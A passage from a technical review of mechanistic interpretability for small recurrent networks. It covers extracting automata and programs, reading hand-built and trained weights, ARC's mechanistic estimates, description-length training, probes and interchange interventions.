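where m is the length of the shorter string, n is the length of the shortest continuation (0 here), and C is an unknown constant. Since G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m. Take G = 0.1 and two strings of equal length. Going from two symbols to four multiplies $G^{-m}$ by 100, while the number of continuations in the training set falls from 511 to 127. The right-hand side is then about 25 times larger, so the longer strings merge more easily.

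Small initial weights help because they make G small, and more training data helps because it increases N. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both. All the networks fitted their training data, but accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50%, which is chance, to 100% once the initial weights were small enough and there was enough data. The networks that stayed at 50% kept the complete tree.

The condition also explains why redundant states remain. Short strings may never satisfy it, and some longer pairs may never come close enough for the interaction to take effect. The final automaton had far more than two states, but Hopcroft's algorithm reduced it to the two-state parity automaton. This reduction rules out errors that a perfect fit to the training data would not reveal, such as a wrong transition from a state that only ten-symbol strings reach.

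The network merged 103,460 pairs of strings, and the two strings in each pair had the same future outputs. This supports the extraction more than the theory. Once a network fits its training data, two strings with nearly the same hidden state must have nearly the same outputs, so the outputs of merged pairs could hardly have differed. About a million pairs in the training set have the same parity and could have merged, but only about a tenth did. The sharp boundary is better evidence for the theory, because a network can fit the training data on either side of it.

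The simple version of the theory doesn't predict the tree phase, because it predicts that agreeing pairs approach each other from the start. Van Rossem and Saxe extended it to let the two hidden states learn at different speeds. A longer string passes through the recurrent weights more often, so its state should move faster, and the pair can drift apart before merging. In the experiment, pairs did this more often when their strings differed more in length. The average distance between all hidden states never fell during training, so the merging was not just an overall contraction.

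The results were similar with tanh units and for random automata with up to seven states. But the theory ignores that all the hidden states depend on the same weights, and it covers only pairs of states that are already close. It explains why nearby states merge, but doesn't fully explain how a network learns parity.

### From hidden states to Python code

An automaton with many states can be as hard to read as the network it came from. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the further step of turning states into a short program. For each task, their method searches for a very small recurrent network with perfect test accuracy. It then simplifies the weights, matches the hidden states to bits or integers, and searches for simple formulas that reproduce the transitions and outputs.

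For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which correspond to two bits, the current output and the carry. With input bits c and d and carry b, the extracted program computes

$$\text{output} = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad \text{new carry} = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. This is the usual method of adding column by column. The researchers also used a program verifier to prove that the code adds binary numbers of any length correctly, although the proof covers the program and not the network.

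The choice of coordinates for embeddings is arbitrary, and so is the choice for hidden units if the update has no squashing function. The simplification step deals with this freedom in the hidden units. Without it, the program for summing the last five numbers had variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, whereas the simplified version just stored the five numbers and added them.

The method solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 and failed on 13 of the tasks that the method solved. The 62 tasks included only those that the networks could learn, so 52% is the success rate for extraction alone.

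The method's successes included running parity and the running sum modulo 3, but it failed on the sums modulo 4 to 8. It found the parity of the last two or three bits but not of the last four. To find a code, the method tries every way of assigning $2^b$ clusters to strings of b bits, and the size of this search may be one reason it failed on four bits. There are 40,320 ways for three bits and about 21 trillion for four.

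Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or non-linearity put a few wrong integers into the transition table, so no simple formula fitted it. In others, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, the hidden state stored information in continuous variables, so a finite automaton was the wrong description, as Kolen had warned.

### Networks that imitate a random process

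In all these tasks, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. A hidden Markov model instead moves randomly between a few discrete states, with fixed probabilities, and emits a symbol at each step with probabilities that depend on its state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to imitate such models. Their simplest model has two states. One emits the symbol 1 with 99% probability, the other emits 3 with 99% probability, and the model has a 5% chance of switching state at each step.

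The networks had up to 200 ReLU units and received a vector of random numbers at each step. A separate random draw turned the readout's scores into an output symbol but did not affect the hidden state. Training compared the distribution of whole output sequences with the target distribution because no single sequence was correct. The trained networks reproduced how often each symbol occurred, how often the output changed and which symbols followed which.

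When Torre and colleagues removed the random input, the network's activity always settled at a single point, rather than having a separate resting point for each state of the model, as one might expect. With the random input, the activity moved around a closed loop. It lingered in slow regions, each of which favoured one output, until the noise pushed it into what they call a kick-zone, from which it moved quickly to the next slow region.

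The extraction procedure for parity doesn't work here because the input is a vector of real numbers, so there is no finite list of transitions from each state. The slow regions also don't match the model's states one to one. When the researchers extended the two-state model to a chain of up to five states, the networks formed no additional slow regions. They produced the intermediate output probabilities through the readout's alignment with the loop. Counting the slow regions would therefore give the wrong number of states for the longer chains, even though the network reproduces their output statistics.

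## Reading the weights of very small networks

An extracted automaton describes a network's states and transitions, but not how the weights produce them. In very small networks, researchers can try to work this out by reading the weights directly. Networks with hand-chosen weights are a useful place to start, because the purpose of each weight is known.

### A hand-built LSTM for the Reber grammar

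In *Toy LSTM in p5js*, the blogger xrcyz chose the weights of a simplified LSTM for the Reber grammar without any training. The input is a one-hot vector with one entry per letter. The stored vector has six entries, one per grammar state, and the entry for the current state should be about 1 and the others near 0.

The current letter alone often doesn't determine which entry to write. In the earlier table of the grammar, T leads from state 1 to state 2, but it also leads from state 3 back to itself. The network therefore tries to write a 1 into the entry for state 2 at every T, and a gate blocks the attempt if state 3 is active. With $m_3$ for the entry of state 3, the gate is

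$$\sigma\big(30\,(0.75 - m_3)\big)$$

This is almost 1 when $m_3 = 0$ and about 0.0006 when $m_3 = 1$.

xrcyz found that a long run of T's eventually activates state 2 by mistake, because the gate never closes completely. The entry for state 3 also fades by about 0.7% per step, since its forget gate is 0.993 instead of 1, and this fading opens the blocking gate further. With the published weights, about thirty T's in a row cause the error. If both branches at state 3 are equally likely, a run that long follows only about one in a billion arrivals at state 3, so tests on random strings would almost certainly miss this fault, which can be found by reading the weights.

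### Storing open brackets

One unit per state becomes impractical when a task has many states. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, studied strings of nested brackets with k types of bracket and at most m open at once. To know which closing bracket can come next, a network has to remember the open brackets in order, as a stack (a list in which items are added and removed only at the end). With k = 100,000 and m = 3, there are about $10^{15}$ possible stacks, and one unit per stack would require that many units. The researchers proved that 150 are enough for an LSTM and 300 for a simple recurrent network.

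Their basic LSTM construction divides the internal state into m slots. Each slot holds a one-hot vector for one open bracket, or zeros if it is empty. For two types and the string ([]), the slots change as follows:

| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| [ | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| ] | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| ) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |

When the network reads an opening bracket, the candidate vector contains the bracket's code for every slot, but the input gate opens only for the first empty one. When it reads a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the last full slot. The gates can act on the right slot because the output gate lets only the top of the stack into the hidden state.

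This version needs mk units. To reduce this number, Hewitt and colleagues replace each one-hot code with a binary number followed by its complement, so that 101 becomes 101010. All codes then have the same number of 1s, so the dot product of two codes is largest when they match. With a few extra units per slot, the total is $3m\lceil \log_2 k\rceil - m$.

A simple recurrent network has only one recurrent matrix, which cannot shift the stack one way for opening brackets and the other way for closing brackets. In the second-order networks of Giles and colleagues, each symbol has its own recurrent matrix, which would solve the problem. The construction for simple networks instead computes both shifted stacks at every step, in separate halves of the hidden state. The current symbol's column of the input matrix then adds a large negative number to the unwanted half, which sets it to zero.

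No network can use much less memory. If each of d units stores p bits, the network has at most $2^{dp}$ different hidden states, and it has to distinguish $k^m$ full stacks. This gives

$$d \ge \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

*The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a blog post about the result, points out that the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The construction relies on gates that are exactly 0 or 1, which requires large weights, whereas training usually starts from small ones. Many other weight settings could produce the same predictions.

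Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs with the number of units given by their formula, on strings with up to 128 bracket types and a nesting depth of up to 5. After 20 million training symbols, the error in predicting the correct closing bracket was below 0.01%, even on strings up to twice as long as those in training. For the larger settings, the training data covered only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks can't have learned a separate, unrelated state for each one. This is good evidence that they learned something like a stack, but the experiment measured only predictions, so it doesn't show that they used the slots and gates of the proof.

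### A trained LSTM for addition modulo 113

Yurshevich and Khomich worked in the other direction, from trained weights to an algorithm. Their LSTM has 113 hidden units and reads two numbers, a and b, as one-hot vectors. Unlike in a standard LSTM, the hidden state is just the ReLU of the internal state. Two linear layers then turn the hidden state into one score for each possible answer.

To simplify the network, they treated the forget gate as a constant F and left out the input gates and the tanh. Write $e_a$ and $e_b$ for the two one-hot vectors. The internal state after the first number is $s_1 = W_g e_a + b_g$, and after the second it is

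$$s_2 = \big[F \odot s_1 + U_g\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1) + b_g\big] + W_g e_b$$

The part in brackets depends only on a, which has 113 possible values, so a researcher can compute it once for each value and store the results in a table u. The last term is column b of $W_g$, since multiplying by a one-hot vector selects a column. That makes $W_g$ a second lookup table, v, and the whole network becomes

$$\text{scores} = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u(a) + v(b)\big)$$

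where W is the product of the two output layers. An embedding would also allow this step, but the second table would then be a product of two matrices instead of a single trained one.

In a real LSTM, the gates at the second step depend on both numbers, so $s_2$ is not generally a sum of two separate parts. The simplified model's accuracy was about 5 points lower than the original's. Over all 12,769 pairs, that would be about 640 answers the simplification doesn't explain.

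The two tables turned out to be almost identical and highly periodic. For each hidden unit, the entries for 0 to 112 follow a wave with a single frequency f, apart from a constant. Adding two such waves gives a quantity that depends on a + b:

$$\cos(\omega a) + \cos(\omega b) = 2\cos\!\Big(\omega\,\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\omega\,\frac{a-b}{2}\Big), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi f}{113}$$

The columns of W are also waves, each with one dominant frequency. As a result, the score for a candidate answer c contains terms of the form

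$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi f}{113}\,(c - a - b)\Big)$$

for many frequencies f. If c is correct, every cosine is 1 and the terms add up. Otherwise they have different signs and largely cancel. For addition modulo 5 with frequencies 1 to 4, for example, the sum is 4 for the correct answer and −1 for every other answer.

The scores also contain terms with c + a + b, which add up when c is the negative of the correct answer. For 100 + 50, these terms favour 76, while the correct answer is 37. Yurshevich and Khomich concluded that the network distinguishes the correct answer from its negative with 113 constants, one for each possible answer, which it has to learn one by one. As evidence, they report that the network was more likely to get a sum wrong if the training data didn't contain that sum. If they are right, a network that had grokked addition still relied partly on memorised values.

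Their derivation of the scores ignores the final ReLU, but a network needs that ReLU to get every pair right. Without it, each score would be the sum of one number that depends on a and another that depends on b. For each fixed a, the correct answer and the answer that is 1 too high each take every possible value exactly once as b varies, and the same holds for each fixed b as a varies. The two answers' scores therefore have the same average over all pairs, so the correct answer cannot score higher on every pair. A full explanation would have to include the ReLU's effect.

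The result also provides little evidence about recurrence, because the network takes only two steps and uses its recurrent weights once, to build the table u. It never has to keep updating a running total, as a network that adds a long list of numbers would. After the simplification, it is a feedforward network with two lookup tables. Yurshevich and Khomich also trained this simplified version directly. It grokked when the output matrix was a product of two matrices, but not when it was a single matrix. This is further evidence that splitting a matrix can change learning even if the set of possible functions stays the same.

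### A network with ten weights

In the AlgZoo networks trained to find the second-largest number, each input is a single real number, so the input matrix has one column. In the largest network that ARC discusses in detail, that matrix has 16 of the 432 weights. The units are ReLUs, so a researcher can rescale them until the nonzero input weights become 1 or −1. Any remaining difficulty in interpreting the network comes from the recurrent weights and the readout, so removing an embedding could not reduce it.

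ARC studied three of these networks and also built a better version of each by hand:

| Weights | Hidden units | Numbers read | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden units) |

The hand-built network for two numbers has the weights

$$W_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_h = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_o = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

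After the first number, $x_0$, the two units hold ReLU($x_0$) and ReLU($-x_0$). Their difference is $x_0$, whatever its sign. After the second number, the units hold ReLU($x_1 - x_0$) and ReLU($x_0 - x_1$), and the readout gives the scores $x_1 - x_0$ for the first position and $x_0 - x_1$ for the second. For the inputs 0.3 and −1.2, the scores are −1.5 and 1.5, so the network correctly picks the second position.

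The trained network has the same signs, but its weights don't match as neatly. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The ReLUs divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions, and in each region

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

with positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ that differ between regions. The correct answer requires Δ to be positive when $x_0 > x_1$ and negative when $x_0 < x_1$. In four regions, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the answer changes, so there the coefficients have to be almost equal. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048.

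This small mismatch causes the errors. It turns the boundary between the two answers slightly away from the line $x_0 = x_1$, and the network is wrong in the thin wedges between them. The test inputs are normally distributed, so every direction in the plane is equally likely, and the wedges cover a fraction of about

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2{,}048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of all inputs. This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network.

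### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

The calculation is what ARC calls a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from its weights instead of from running it on sample inputs. ARC treats the explanation of a trained network as an estimate of this kind. Such an estimate can be as crude as guessing 10%, before any analysis, for a network that chooses between ten positions.

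One of the two ways ARC judges an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. A thousand random sequences, for instance, would measure an accuracy of 95.3% with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a useful mechanistic estimate that takes the same computation should have no more error than that. ARC made outperforming random sampling its main research goal in 2025 (*Competing with sampling*). For the ten-weight network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as precise as tens of thousands of samples would have given.

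The other test is surprise accounting, which Hilton, a researcher at ARC, had described in June 2024. It counts how many bits of coincidence remain after an explanation is given. Surprise can come from the explanation, if it depends on checks that could easily have come out differently, and from the network's accuracy, if that is still surprising once the explanation is known. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

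For the ten-weight network, the count is:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four recurrent weights is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after these checks, because the predicted error rate is nearly exact. ARC finds it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to tune the nearly equal coefficients. But ARC judged the 40-bit figure rather than measuring it, so the claim of full understanding is less precise than the table suggests.

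The region-by-region method cannot work for long sequences because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to avoid checking each region separately. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network, though with less confidence.

### The network with 432 weights

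The network that reads ten numbers has too many regions for this approach, so ARC looked for hidden units with a recognisable function. Numbering the units from 0, they found that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other units. At each step they follow approximately these rules, where x is the new input and the values on the right are from the previous step:

$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - n_2 - n_4)$$

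Together they keep track of the largest number so far. For the start of a sequence, 0.3, −1.2, 2.0, 0.9, the rules give:

| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Unit 2 holds the maximum up to the previous input, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. If all inputs so far are negative, both units stay at 0.

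Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest input. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the second most recent input out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the third most recent. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it then drops to the second-largest. The hand-built network with 22 units computes all ten of them and reaches 99%.

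These five units are not enough to explain the trained network. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. The rules are also approximate, and their errors matter more for units that depend on several others. ARC therefore has no way to estimate the network's 95.3% accuracy as well as sampling does, and has challenged other researchers to find one.

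Readers of the announcement have contributed partial explanations. One found that the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 is close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall, but about 95% in some subsets. It doesn't explain how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

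Keane, another reader, set all inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%, so its mistakes must come from the other eight numbers interfering. In this simpler setting, the hidden state moves along a spiral with each step, and the readout converts the angle into a position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Once we know which ReLUs are active, the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix for each pair of positions, which standard linear methods can analyse.

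This account describes the network well, but it rests partly on observed activations and covers an easier set of inputs than the original task. Hilton replied by asking whether Keane could deduce the correlations from the weights and use them to estimate accuracy. He later called the progress in the thread "fairly marginal" and said he didn't recall any other specific work on these models in the previous six months.

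ARC has also launched a contest for mechanistic estimates of the average outputs of feedforward networks, with $50,000 in prizes for its first phase. The networks are untrained and have 32 hidden layers. Hilton explained that trained networks would be harder to use because contestants could fit statistical predictors to many examples in advance. A successful method might eventually help with the 432-weight network, but the contest doesn't test this.

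### Training networks to have a short description

Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for being easy to read. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, changed the objective so that simplicity counts. They minimised

$$|G| + |D:G|$$

where |G| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:G| is the number needed to encode the training data using its predictions. A large network may predict better, but it has to save more bits on the data than it adds to the description.

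The description lists the units, their connections and their weights, with each weight stored as a fraction. A penalty on the description's length differs greatly from an L2 penalty on squared weights. Under the paper's encoding, a weight of 15 takes about 12 bits, while 0.37, stored as 37/100, takes about 29. The L2 penalty is more than 1,600 times as large for 15 as for 0.37.

Gradient descent cannot add or remove units, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm. Over 25,000 generations, it randomly changed the weights, connections and units in a population of 125,000 networks and kept the networks with better scores.

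One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, with one-hot inputs for a, b and a marker # that begins and ends each string. The resulting network has a single hidden unit, which counts. Each a adds 2 and a constant subtracts 1 at every step, so the count rises by 1 for an a and falls by 1 for a b. To get probabilities, the network replaces negative scores with 0 and divides by the total. For the string aabb:

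| Symbol read | Count | Score for a | Score for b | Score for # | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| # | 0 | 7/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | a |
| a | 1 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| a | 2 | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| b | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | # |

The score for the end marker never changes. It is the highest score after the last b because every other score is then zero or negative. The same table holds for any n, which proves, as no finite test could, that the network's probabilities are correct to within one part in a million for strings of every length.

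Lan and colleagues also trained 84 versions of standard recurrent networks, some with L1 or L2 penalties. The best scored 99.8% on the predictable symbols of much longer test strings, but a network that kept predicting b and missed the end of every string would score about the same, because the test strings had about 500 b's on average. The new networks differed from the standard ones in more than their objective, since they could use exact counters and assign a probability of zero, which a softmax cannot do.

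The method found a network that adds two binary numbers using the same algorithm that Michaud and colleagues later extracted as a program. The network adds the two digits and the carry, halves the total and rounds down to get the new carry, and subtracts twice the new carry from the total to get the output digit. Here the proof of correctness covers the network itself, not only a program derived from it.

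The search failed on nested brackets of two types. Lan and colleagues built a correct network with 23 units by hand, which stores the whole stack as one integer in base 3. Pushing a bracket multiplies the integer by 3 and adds 1 or 2, and popping one divides by 3. Hewitt and colleagues rule out this encoding by limiting the number of bits per unit. The hand-built network had a total description length of 147,804, compared with 148,497 for the best network from the search. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective, but the search didn't find it. Lan and colleagues suggest that a partly built stack may offer no advantage, which leaves the search without useful intermediate steps.

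Later work separates the effect of the training objective from that of the search for weights. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) returned to strings of a's and b's with a standard LSTM, which could solve the task perfectly with suitable weights. According to the summary in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025), LSTMs trained with L1 or L2 penalties still failed to learn the correct rule, and only the description-length objective had the correct solution as a minimum. A likely reason is that exact counting needs gates very close to 0 or 1, which requires large weights, and L1 and L2 penalties increase with weight size.

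An objective that selects for short descriptions produces networks that are easy to read. These networks show what a simple solution looks like, but an ordinary network trained on the same task may work differently.

### Storing facts by hand

In 2026, two researchers made hand-building a test of how well people understand ordinary trained networks. They challenged others to write down, without using gradient descent, weights that store as many random facts as a trained network of the same size. Each fact assigns a random label to a pair of symbols, so there is no rule to find. The network is feedforward and has the same form as the simplified LSTM for addition modulo 113, with one lookup table per symbol, a ReLU and an output matrix.

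Their own solution assigns each label a set of hidden units and chooses the lookup tables so that all of these units are off whenever the label is correct. Active units lower the scores of their labels, so the correct label scores exactly 0, and a wrong label scores below 0 unless all of its units happen to be off too.

With a required accuracy of 90%, the number of stored facts grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, as in trained networks, but was about 9.7 times smaller than in trained networks. When the researchers kept their lookup tables and trained only the output matrix, the gap shrank to a factor of about 3.5. At least part of the gap must therefore come from how training sets the lookup tables.

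Closing the gap wouldn't be enough to explain a trained network, because trained networks seem to identify labels by which units are on rather than which are off. The researchers also know a construction that stores every possible pair perfectly if there is one more hidden unit than there are symbols. The first symbol switches off all but one of the main hidden units, and the second writes the label's number into the remaining unit. They limited the challenge to smaller hidden layers, partly because training seems unlikely to find this solution.

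## Changing the hidden state to test an explanation

Reading the weights explained a ten-weight network almost completely, but a 432-weight network only in part. For larger networks, researchers usually work with activations instead. Decoding a variable from the hidden state shows that the information is there, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

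### Decoding a variable with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen variable from a network's activations. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2018), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal How Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to compare two explanations of the same behaviour. Their networks read arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, one symbol at a time, and output the value. A network could work out each bracket separately and set the outer result aside, or it could keep a single running total and remember whether the current bracket counts as plus or minus. For (8 − (5 − 2)), the two strategies need different intermediate values:

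| Last symbol read | Value of the current bracket | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 (with 8 set aside) | 3 |
| 2 | 3 (with 8 set aside) | 5 |
| first closing bracket | 5 | 5 |

Hupkes and colleagues trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on the hidden states of GRUs to predict the values that each strategy would compute. The probes predicted the running total more accurately, which suggests that the networks accumulated a total as they read.

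But a probe can succeed on information that the network ignores. Suppose a parity network has a hidden unit that copies the current parity but has no outgoing weights. A probe can read the parity from this unit perfectly, yet changing the unit has no effect on the output. More data doesn't fix this. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) fitted probes by ordinary least squares to a toy transformer, using every possible input. The probes decoded the variable, but changing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the output as it should have. Ridge regression, which penalises large probe weights, mostly found directions that the network did use, provided the researchers chose the penalty's strength by testing interventions. The penalty favours directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight is enough to read them.

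*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations for the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the objects' activations, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. A probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones may be memorising words. This control measures the probe's capacity but cannot show whether the network uses the variable.

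### An interchange intervention on parity

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input and a donor input, replaces selected hidden-state activations in the base run with those from the donor run, and lets the base run continue. If those activations carry the variable of interest, the final output should match the donor's value of that variable.

A hand-built parity network shows how this works. Its two hidden units, u and v, output 1 if their total input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With x for the one-hot entry of the symbol 1, the update is

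$$u' = 1 \text{ if } u - v + x \ge 1, \qquad v' = 1 \text{ if } u - v + x \ge 2$$

The network starts at (0,0), and its output is u − v, the parity so far. The states (0,0) and (1,1) both mean "even", and (1,0) means "odd".

In one example, the base prefix is 110, the donor prefix is 100, and the suffix is 010. After the prefixes, the hidden state (u, v) is (0,0) in the base run and (1,0) in the donor run. Without an intervention, the base run ends with the answer 1, because 110010 contains three 1s. With the donor's parity, the answer should be 0. Copying both units into the base run changes its state to (1,0), and the suffix then takes the network through (1,0), (1,1) and (0,0), so the answer is 0. Copying u alone also changes the state to (1,0), so the answer is again 0. Copying v alone leaves the state at (0,0), and the answer stays 1.

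Copying both units succeeds in all 512 combinations of three-bit base prefixes, donor prefixes and suffixes, but copying either unit alone succeeds in only 336, or 66%. So u does not carry the parity by itself, although a single example could suggest that it does. Copying nothing succeeds in 256 combinations, because the base and the donor have the same parity half of the time, so success rates on this task have to be compared with 50%.

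Copying only some of the units can also create a state that the network never reaches on its own. For example, copying u = 0 from the donor into a base with v = 1 gives (0,1). The network's behavior from such a state is weak evidence about how it normally computes.

### Three hypotheses about a repeated sequence

The parity example tests which units hold one bit. The repeat task of Csordás and colleagues requires a network to hold up to nine symbols in order. They trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 hidden units, five networks of each size. While repeating a sequence, each network received its previous output as its next input. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new sequences without error, those with 64 units repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated nearly all of them.

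The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace, a separate set of directions in the hidden state. These directions may not line up with individual units, so the researchers kept the GRU's weights fixed and trained a rotation of the hidden state, assigning each rotated coordinate to at most one position. To test the result, they swapped the coordinates for some positions between two runs. If the base sequence is "f d g c" and the donor sequence is "b h a e", swapping positions 1 and 3 should make the base run output "b d a c".

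The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols, such as bd, da and ac. Pairs would help a network that receives its own output, because after producing d it could look up the pair that begins with d.

The researchers based their third hypothesis on the behavior of the update gates. In the smallest networks, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. These GRUs multiply each new symbol's contribution by the update gate, so if the gates close fast enough, each symbol is added to the state with a smaller magnitude than the one before. The researchers therefore proposed that a symbol has the same direction at every position and that its magnitude encodes the position. They called this an onion representation because the network has to peel off the largest layer to reach the next one.

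To replace a symbol at position j, they added a scaled difference between two learned vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

The intervention learns a vector e for each symbol, separate from the GRU's own embeddings. It also learns g, γ, β and b, each with one entry per hidden unit. The table shows how often each intervention produced exactly the intended sequence.

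| Hidden units | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The columns are not fully comparable because the first intervention changed about half of the positions at once, while the other two changed one symbol at a time, which is easier. The 18% for 256 units might therefore improve in a single-symbol test. But this difference in difficulty cannot plausibly explain why both subspace interventions almost always failed in the smallest networks.

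### How magnitude can encode order

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy version of this scheme. With one-hot vectors in place of their learned embeddings, it is easy to follow by hand. The first symbol enters the state at full size, and each later one at 0.4 times the size of the one before. For the symbols a, b and c, the sequence "b c a" gives

$$h = (0,1,0) + 0.4\,(0,0,1) + 0.16\,(1,0,0) = (0.16,\ 1,\ 0.4)$$

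The largest entry belongs to b, so the network outputs b and subtracts it at full size. This leaves (0.16, 0, 0.4), so c comes next. Subtracting 0.4 from the entry for c leaves only a. The factor has to be below 0.5 so that all later symbols together add up to less than the current one. With 0.4, they add up to at most two thirds of the current one, even if they are all the same symbol.

To change the second symbol from c to a, a researcher adds 0.4 times the vector for a minus the vector for c to the hidden state, which gives (0.56, 1, 0). The network then outputs b, a, a, as intended. No fixed direction represents "the symbol at position 2", because the entry for a combines contributions from every position where a occurs.

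This is why ordinary probes failed on the smallest networks, which had 64 units. A linear probe recovered the whole sequence in 1% of cases, and a probe with a hidden layer in 4%. A probe that subtracted one symbol at a time recovered it in 97%. Someone who tried only the first two probes would probably have concluded that the hidden state didn't contain the sequence, even though the network stored it and used it.

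*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists the result as a counterexample to the strong form of that hypothesis, which holds that networks represent all features as directions. The evidence for non-linear storage in the small networks is good, partly because the researchers checked that their subspace method could work at this size. They trained other GRUs that received only blank inputs while repeating. With 64 units, these networks solved the task perfectly, and swapping subspaces for pairs succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 41% for the magnitude intervention.

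This control also weakens one explanation for magnitude storage. Csordás and colleagues point out that 30 symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, too many for each to have an independent direction in 64 dimensions, while magnitude storage needs only 30 directions. But the networks with blank inputs also had 64 dimensions and found a linear solution, so lack of space cannot be the whole reason. Receiving its own output probably also pushed the network towards a code from which it could remove one symbol at a time.

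The magnitude intervention is less informative about the larger networks, where it worked as well, or nearly as well, as swapping subspaces. Their gates shut sharply at different times, which freezes separate groups of units for separate positions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention can imitate this pattern because each unit has its own rate of decay. For the same reason, the formula can change the direction of a symbol's vector as well as shrink it, so its success doesn't prove that magnitude alone encodes position. The decay does matter, since accuracy in the networks with 64 units fell from 87% to 21% when the researchers fixed γ and β at 1.

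In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found such a rotation in an LSTM with 128 hidden units that repeats English words, using 42 phonemes. Each phoneme's contribution shrank and changed direction with position. An intervention with an explicit rotation worked better than the one based on the GRU formula, although its scaling function had fewer parameters. The architecture and data were different, so the small GRUs may not rotate their symbols in the same way.

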